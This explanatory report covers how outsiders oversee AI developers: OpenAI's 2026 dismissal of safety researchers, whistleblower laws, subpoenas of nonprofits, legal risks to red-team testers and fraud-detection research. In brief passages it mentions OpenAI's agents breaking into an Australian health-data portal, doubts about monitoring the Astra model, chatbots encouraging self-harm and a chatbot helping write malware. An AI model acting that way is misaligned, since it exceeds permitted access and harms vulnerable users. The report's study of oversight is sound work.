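An employee who leaked DeepSeek's logs so that outsiders could check its training figures would take a considerable risk. Testers and campaigners also face legal risks. Many newsrooms and research groups depend on money from people or companies with an interest in what they publish.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

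OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say publicly what information was involved or what the three had done with it.

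A letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October gave more detail. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time and was a co-author of METR's account of the breach. OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

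The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

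In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied being the source of an article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors' access.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule about how to send certain details while doing a job that OpenAI had given him. Whether that justified dismissal depends on what the messages contained, and the disappearing-message setting may have erased the best evidence for either side. The setting is weak evidence of a leak, because many people use it for ordinary privacy. No public document confirms Balesni's explanation of OpenAI's motive.

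OpenAI had already let Greenblatt study the breach, and had pointed Congress to METR's and Redwood's assessments when it answered Casar in August. But permission to study one incident would not extend to studying the design of other models.

The dismissals may discourage other employees, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Colleagues who don't know which message led to Korbak's dismissal can't tell what is safe to send. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

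Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said that his dismissal followed a memo he had shared with outside researchers for comment. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns "internally and with the public" without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

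### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain disclosures. They differ most in whom an employee may tell:

| | California | EU | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees who report legal violations; safety-risk staff who report catastrophic risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Employees and independent contractors |
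| What they may report | Violations of SB 53 and other laws; a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could allow theft of AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | The employer's internal channel or a public authority | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
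| A journalist | Not listed | Only under certain conditions | Not listed |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of its requirements, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk and the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a category LawAI considers ambiguous. Korbak would probably have fallen within it, while an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not.

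The law also requires an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the employer must update the whistleblower every month and, every quarter, share summaries with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

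These protections are useful even below the high threshold for catastrophic risk because they also cover reports of SB 53 violations, such as a large developer skipping a test promised in its safety framework. But the employee has to report the violation to one of the listed recipients. FindLaw's text of the section lists the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, METR or Redwood, so the section would probably not have protected the three OpenAI researchers even if they had warned Greenblatt of a grave danger.

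Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law's whistleblower protections aren't good enough as written, though California could make up for this in how it interprets them.

Federal law gives AI employees only partial whistleblower protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies if their disclosure concerns securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's restrictive severance and confidentiality terms, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). These terms included the exit agreements that Vox had exposed.

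Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close some of these gaps. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* says the bill would protect whistleblowers who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has not broken federal law.

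However, the bill does not expressly cover a company that ignores its own safety rules. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends adding this, and argues that such a law would have covered many of the concerns employees took to the press. Its example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had rushed the testing to meet a release date, while OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners". Even with this amendment, the bill would protect only an employee who took that complaint to a supervisor or an official, not one who took it to the Post.

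Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go to the press after making an official report if nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They may go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an official report would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. The directive offers little protection to an OpenAI employee in San Francisco, and it does not cover conduct that is alarming but legal.

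AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants Congress to add a similar provision to the federal bill. The provision would protect public disclosure when reporting through other channels has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. For now, an American employee who gives a reporter a document has to rely mostly on staying anonymous.

### When companies have good reason for secrecy

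AI developers do have information they should keep secret. A description of an unpatched security flaw could help an attacker, and stolen model weights would give a thief the model without its developer's safeguards. Competitors could copy a training method that cost a lot to develop. The arrest of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room also gave OpenAI a recent reason to worry about spying.

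Users also have an interest in secrecy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and an employee who copied their conversations as evidence of a safety problem would expose people who weren't responsible for it. Most users whose conversations were leaked would have no say in the matter, whereas the family of Thongbue Wongbandue chose to give Reuters his chats with Meta's bot.

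These reasons apply to some documents much more than others. OpenAI's exit agreements contained nothing that would help a hacker, and the clause forbidding people to mention the agreement mainly protected the company's reputation. E-mails warning of poor monitoring are harder to judge, because they may describe a weakness that still exists. Reporters can often publish the warning without the technical details, much as the researchers who found the German wiki removed personal information from their copy.

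American trade-secret law also distinguishes between recipients. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a person who tells a journalist. That is a reasonable compromise if the official acts on the information, but otherwise the public may never hear of the problem, because California exempts AI whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests.

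### Subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI has also used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, by NBC News's count, including Encode, which had worked on SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Calvin accused OpenAI of using intimidation tactics.

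Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief in support of Musk. He said this raised legitimate questions about who was funding OpenAI's critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Subpoenas to outsiders are normal in American civil cases, and a company sued by a rival has good reason to ask whether that rival is paying its other opponents.

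This would explain a narrow question about Musk's money better than it explains the subpoenas OpenAI sent. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, said he had no connection with Musk and would gladly have said so. But by his account, OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

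A broad request can do damage even if a judge later narrows it. A small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to object, and former employees may stop talking to a group that could have to hand over their names. These effects don't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. The Midas Project continued to criticise OpenAI after the subpoena, and accused it of breaking SB 53 twice the following year.

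### The legal risks of testing

People who test a chatbot from outside usually accept its terms of service. These terms commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, collecting outputs automatically or trying to work out how the system operates. Testers may have to break these rules to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can then close the tester's account, which ends the study, or sue for breach of contract.

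The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, adds a criminal risk by punishing people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

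A tester who types unwelcome questions into a public chatbot therefore seems unlikely to commit a federal crime merely by breaking its terms of service. The risk is greater for someone who gets past a technical barrier, such as a login or a block on their account. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy does not clearly cover a reporter who tests for racial bias or bad voting advice, since neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

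The New York Times's copyright lawsuit shows how a company can use its terms of use against a tester. The newspaper had used prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke those terms. The newspaper's lawyer answered that the Times had simply used the product to look for copied work. Typing prompts is not hacking in the ordinary sense, but the effort a tester needed to get the outputs does affect how well they represent normal use.

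In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the accounts of people doing such research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, so that companies could not pick only friendly testers.

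The proposal would help most with account closures, which are much more common than lawsuits. It would not give researchers access to a model's inner workings, and it would not bind prosecutors. A company could not protect a tester who produced illegal images from prosecution, so Reuters would still have needed to limit its Grok test to photographs of its own staff. Disclosure rules written for security flaws could work badly for journalists if the rules let the company delay publication until it had fixed the problem.

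### Newsrooms that sell to AI companies or sue them

Since 2023 many publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their articles, while others have sued over the same kind of use. Several of the newsrooms that investigated OpenAI have such a tie to it:

| News organisation | Tie to OpenAI | Its reporting on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vox | Owner Vox Media announced a licensing deal on 29 May 2024 | Exit agreements, earlier that month |
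| The Wall Street Journal | Owner News Corp announced a licensing deal in May 2024 | The Tumbler Ridge account, February 2026; the dismissals, October 2026 |
| The New Yorker | Owner Condé Nast announced a licensing deal in August 2024 | Investigation of Sam Altman, April 2026 |
| Axios | Deal announced in January 2025 that included money for local newsrooms | Test incidents and employees' fears, September and November 2026 |
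| The New York Times | Suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023 | Employees' ignored warnings, September 2026 |

Critics of the deals, including staff unions at Vox Media and The Atlantic, object that publishers are becoming dependent on companies their reporters should scrutinise. Publishers answer that their business side negotiates the contracts and has no say over stories. The table gives some support for this, because four newsrooms published damaging stories while the deals were in place or close to announcement. But it can't show whether editors dropped or softened other stories.

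The Times has the opposite conflict, since unflattering findings about OpenAI could help its lawsuit against the company, or at least its public case. It routinely discloses the suit in articles about OpenAI. Readers can then allow for the conflict, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether it affected the story.

A list of contracts can identify which outlets have deals with AI developers, but researchers have to compare what outlets publish to show that money changes coverage. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that three personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds from companies that had advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' characteristics. They found no such link at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. A similar study of AI could compare how each outlet's coverage changed after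 its deal with how coverage changed over the same period at outlets without one.

Some AI companies own media. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, in April 2026 and said the show would keep its editorial independence. Musk's xAI bought X in 2025. X matters more to investigators because they can publish there and also use it as a source of evidence, as the studies of Grok's images showed. AlgorithmWatch's complaint that X blocked its research is evidence of restricted access, not just a conflict of interest, but it does not show that xAI's ownership was the reason.

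### Philanthropic money

Philanthropists fund a good deal of the reporting and research on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work at established newsrooms and publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which Ganz and Koch's article appeared. One of its funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI and been a major funder of Epoch AI. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic.

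Critics say the donors' interest in catastrophic risk may draw reporters towards it and away from subjects such as working conditions or copyright. They also say that stories that damage OpenAI could benefit Anthropic, a competitor in which Moskovitz invested. Tarbell says its funders have no influence over editorial decisions, and the newsrooms that host its fellows assign and edit their stories. Moskovitz has said that he moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from it personally.

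These safeguards are better at preventing donors from interfering in a story than from influencing which subjects are covered. A donor can influence that choice without contacting an editor, by funding a reporter to cover the donor's main concern. But that reporter may also find things the newsroom could not otherwise have afforded to look for, and the findings can be correct regardless of who funded the work.

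Epoch AI had a more serious problem in 2024, when it disclosed a conflict of interest too late. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more open with them. He said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

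This shows a hidden conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI's money changed a result. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. Epoch was therefore willing to publish a number that embarrassed a funder. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing power.

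## Research on whether exposure changes company conduct

Investigators accept these risks partly because they expect exposure to change what companies do. Few researchers have tested this on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of government agencies and other industries.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, officials inspect an agency's work routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for outsiders to report a problem before responding. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises the case for fire alarms, which is that they use few of Congress's resources, because people with an interest in the agency's work do the watching, and that an agency expecting complaints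 may behave better in advance.

American officials do little direct monitoring of AI developers. California's SB 53 relies mainly on developers' own reports. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes the drawback of such reports, which is that the supervised body has the information but may not want to reveal it. Officials who doubt a developer's report therefore depend largely on outsiders.

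### What an alarm needs to work

Someone outside the company has to be able to see the harm. People in Southaven could hear xAI's turbines, but the Australian government didn't know that OpenAI's agents had broken into its health-data portal until OpenAI told it. The person who sees the harm must also want to report it. Cameron and Gordon give the example that students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when the marks are too high. Similarly, someone who got a chatbot to help write malware has little reason to complain.

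Officials then have to decide whether to believe the alarm. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislator must choose between a new proposal and the existing policy without knowing which one suits her better. An informed outsider tells her that the proposal is better or worse, and may be lying. With probability *v*, someone else reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied then pays a penalty *t*. Lying is worthwhile only if:

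gain from deceiving the legislator > *t* × *v*

If the penalty for lying is 100 and the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected penalty is 20, so the legislator can rule out only lies that would gain less than that. She can also learn from an alarm if she knows that the outsider wants the same outcome, or if someone has spent money or effort in a way that would make sense only if the stakes were high. If none of these conditions holds, she learns nothing from the alarm.

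The researchers who found the posts on the German wiki did well by this standard. They gave their names and published their data, so a false claim would have been easy to expose and damaging to them. An anonymous employee would face a smaller penalty for lying.

Too many alarms can also lead people to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal-court judges whose dissents alert the US Supreme Court to a questionable decision. If a judge also dissents over minor points, the Supreme Court may stop paying attention. A headline about tens of thousands of AI incidents could have the same effect if most turn out to be failed attempts in tests. Cameron and Gordon conclude that the public needs evidence it can check with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused can dismiss the alarm as fake.

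Finally, an authority has to be able and willing to act. Floodlight's thermal footage of xAI's turbines was clear, but neither the state nor the federal regulator acted on it.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated how frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed smaller companies, foreign companies and cases that looked weak, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had started the events that exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

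In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own board or management revealed the fraud:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
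| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The SEC and the auditors, whose job includes looking for false accounts, found fewer than one in five of the cases. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. They attribute this to reporters' incentives, because a big scandal helps a journalist's career more than an accounting irregularity at an obscure company.

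The study credited the media with detection only when the story did not attribute its information to a particular source, named or anonymous. By that rule, many of the stories about OpenAI's internal documents would count as detection by employees. The results therefore support the value of leaks at least as much as the value of reporters' own investigations.

Of the employees who revealed fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where employees revealed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 protects employees who report violations but offers no such reward.

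Some of the groups that detected fraud at other companies have no counterpart for private AI developers. Short sellers need publicly traded shares to bet against, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in September 2026. Industry regulators came across fraud during routine work, but no agency has inspected AI developers for long enough to do the same.

Auditors are the closest parallel to contracted evaluators. Half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those who did not reveal a client's fraud. The 50% figure is imprecise because only about 16 auditors revealed a fraud, but the gap is large. An evaluator may face a similar choice between reporting a problem and getting access to a developer's next model, even if, like METR, it takes no payment.

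The percentages also leave out frauds that nobody discovered. A later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many there were. Andersen's former clients came under closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The results suggest that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The share could be lower for AI safety failures, because false accounts may come to light when the company runs out of cash, while a skipped safety test may never have a visible consequence.

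### What happens after a local newspaper closes

In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) used the closure of 33 American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015 to test whether companies behave better when someone is watching. They took federal penalties against publicly traded companies from a database covering 44 agencies and matched each penalty to the factory, shop or other facility where the violation took place. The closures affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties.

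Heese and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how violations changed at each facility from the three years before its local newspaper closed to the three years after, and subtracted the change over the same period at facilities whose local newspaper survived. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that the violations also became more serious. The extra penalties came to about $1.2 million per closure, or $30,000 per facility.

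The obvious objection is that a declining local economy could both kill a newspaper and lead companies to cut corners. Heese and colleagues have good answers:

- The increase was concentrated among larger companies and those that local papers had covered most, although less visible companies in the same counties faced the same economy.
- It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper to lose.
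- Closures that they could link to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, had the same effect.

Earlier research had given mixed results. Heese and colleagues cite one study in which Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, and another in which American companies did not change executives' pay after the press criticised it.

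The newspaper study applies best to AI companies' facilities, such as xAI's turbines in Southaven, because they stand in one place, local people can notice them, and an agency can impose a fine. The study is much less informative about how OpenAI tests a model. It counts only violations that an agency penalised, so it can't show what reporters would achieve where no agency is enforcing a rule.

It also measures the loss of a county's newspaper, whereas many outlets cover OpenAI. If one of them closed, the others would probably make up for most of the loss. Some specialised work, such as Epoch AI's public estimates of data-centre capacity, would be much harder to replace, so losing it might resemble the closure of a county's only newspaper.

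### What incident databases count

To find out whether AI companies' conduct is getting better or worse, researchers often use three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three depend mainly on news reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the databases, merged duplicates and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They compared 1,901 of these with the SEC filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%.

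A rising count can mislead, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain, because it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Their worked example concerns Americans who discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

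| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that each chatbot conversation had become safer, although the total number of harmful ones still rose. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The simulation gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen. The remaining 32% was inconclusive. The researchers could make the estimate only because OpenAI had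 published data on how its models handled these conversations.

The databases also favour sudden events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two of them define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example of harm the databases miss. They will probably include a lawsuit over a death but may miss the growing dependence of thousands of children.

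*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language reports, and only on the small fraction that someone submits. News archives can have a similar imbalance. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage of AI risks across countries, included 7,983 articles from the United States, 2,114 from Britain and 1,255 from India.

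Famous companies account for many of the entries in the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, each about 6% of the database at the time. In the 2026 comparison with SEC filings, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents. These companies have enormous numbers of users, so some of the concentration is real. But reporters are also more likely to write about a fault in a Tesla than the same fault in a lesser-known company's car.

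Research on how companies respond to incidents has the same weakness. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses described in 9,705 news articles from the three databases. A company that found a fault itself and quietly fixed it would not appear in this data. Using such data to study why companies change would therefore tend to overestimate the influence of the press.

### How far AI news follows company announcements

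The press would be a weak source of warnings about AI companies if reporters mostly wrote up the companies' announcements. Recent research covers the tone of AI news more than the origins of the stories. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage emphasises caution more than coverage elsewhere does, but much of the difference disappears after adjusting for the generally negative tone of the region's news.

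This counts against the idea that American reporters simply repeat the industry's optimism. But a worrying story can also start with a company's own announcement. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "high" level for cybersecurity, so an outlet could have published an alarming article about the model without investigating anything.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has better evidence on how announcements become news, though it covers companies of all kinds. It uses data on 128,131 press releases and whether 17 outlets covered them. A company's record of getting its other releases covered was a better predictor of whether a new release would be covered than the topic was (0.673 versus 0.610, apparently on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing). If the same is true of AI news, an OpenAI announcement gets some of its coverage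 just because it comes from OpenAI.

Both scores are modest, however, and a press release can lead to a critical article. To measure how much reporters rely on company announcements, researchers would have to trace a sample of AI stories to their origins and count how many began with a company's statement rather than a leak, a court filing or the reporter's own test.

### Three views of outside investigation

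Many people who study oversight see outside investigators as a necessary complement to regulators. Dyck and colleagues write that detecting fraud "takes a village", and Cameron and Gordon stress that investigative journalism is important as a source voters can trust. The newspaper study supports this view, since violations rose after newspapers closed even though federal agencies were still enforcing the rules. Similarly, the Guardian's reporters found what Microsoft's own review had missed.

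It is harder to show that exposure changes company conduct without a regulator or court behind it. Allmendinger and colleagues list several companies that acted after AI incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, which often act together. Publicity may have been enough in another case they cite, in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Outsiders could measure those gaps again, which they can't do for most of what happens inside a developer.

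Others consider outside investigation too patchy to rely on and want mandatory reporting and inspection. Mengesha and colleagues call the existing duties narrow and fragmented, and hope their method will encourage governments to introduce systematic reporting. The biases in the databases and the estimate that two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected both support their complaint.

Official duties may also improve detection. After the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard gave American auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The share of frauds they revealed rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The standard may not explain all of the increase, because the scandal may have made everyone more careful. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that new legal protection for employees, introduced in the same period, had any effect.

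A duty to report is not enough if companies can satisfy it with general statements. American law already requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the filings mentioned the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents, either beforehand or in the next filing:

- For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk.
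- The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.
- Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning in a way that referred to the product, technology or harm involved.

Financial filings exist to protect investors, so they are an imperfect guide to how safety reports would work. They still suggest that reporting rules should require specific facts that someone can check. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an example from mining, where injuries fell after American operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Inspection would go further, because inspectors can look for what a company left out, but it takes more of officials' time.

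A third view is that hostile coverage punishes the companies that disclose most, which gives them a reason to look less hard for problems or say less about them. OpenAI made a related complaint that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out. A similar worry affected how METR's investigators drafted their account of the Hugging Face breach.

The statistical part of this argument is sound. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that "companies that invest more in detection surface more violations". OpenAI appears in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but the count alone doesn't show whether this reflects worse conduct, wider use, closer press attention or more candid reporting.

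There is less evidence that companies are punished more for candour than for secrecy. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. But a general warning is less damaging than admitting to a particular failure, and private developers have no public share price. In the German wiki case, critics attacked OpenAI largely for what it had not disclosed, and the company responded the next day by promising a disclosure framework. That is the opposite of what one would expect if candour were punished more, although by then OpenAI could no longer keep the incident secret.

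The danger would be smaller if every large developer had to publish its incidents in the same format, along with how much people used its models and how it searched for problems. Reporters could then compare OpenAI's incident rate with its competitors'. They cannot do this with California's incident reports, which are not public.
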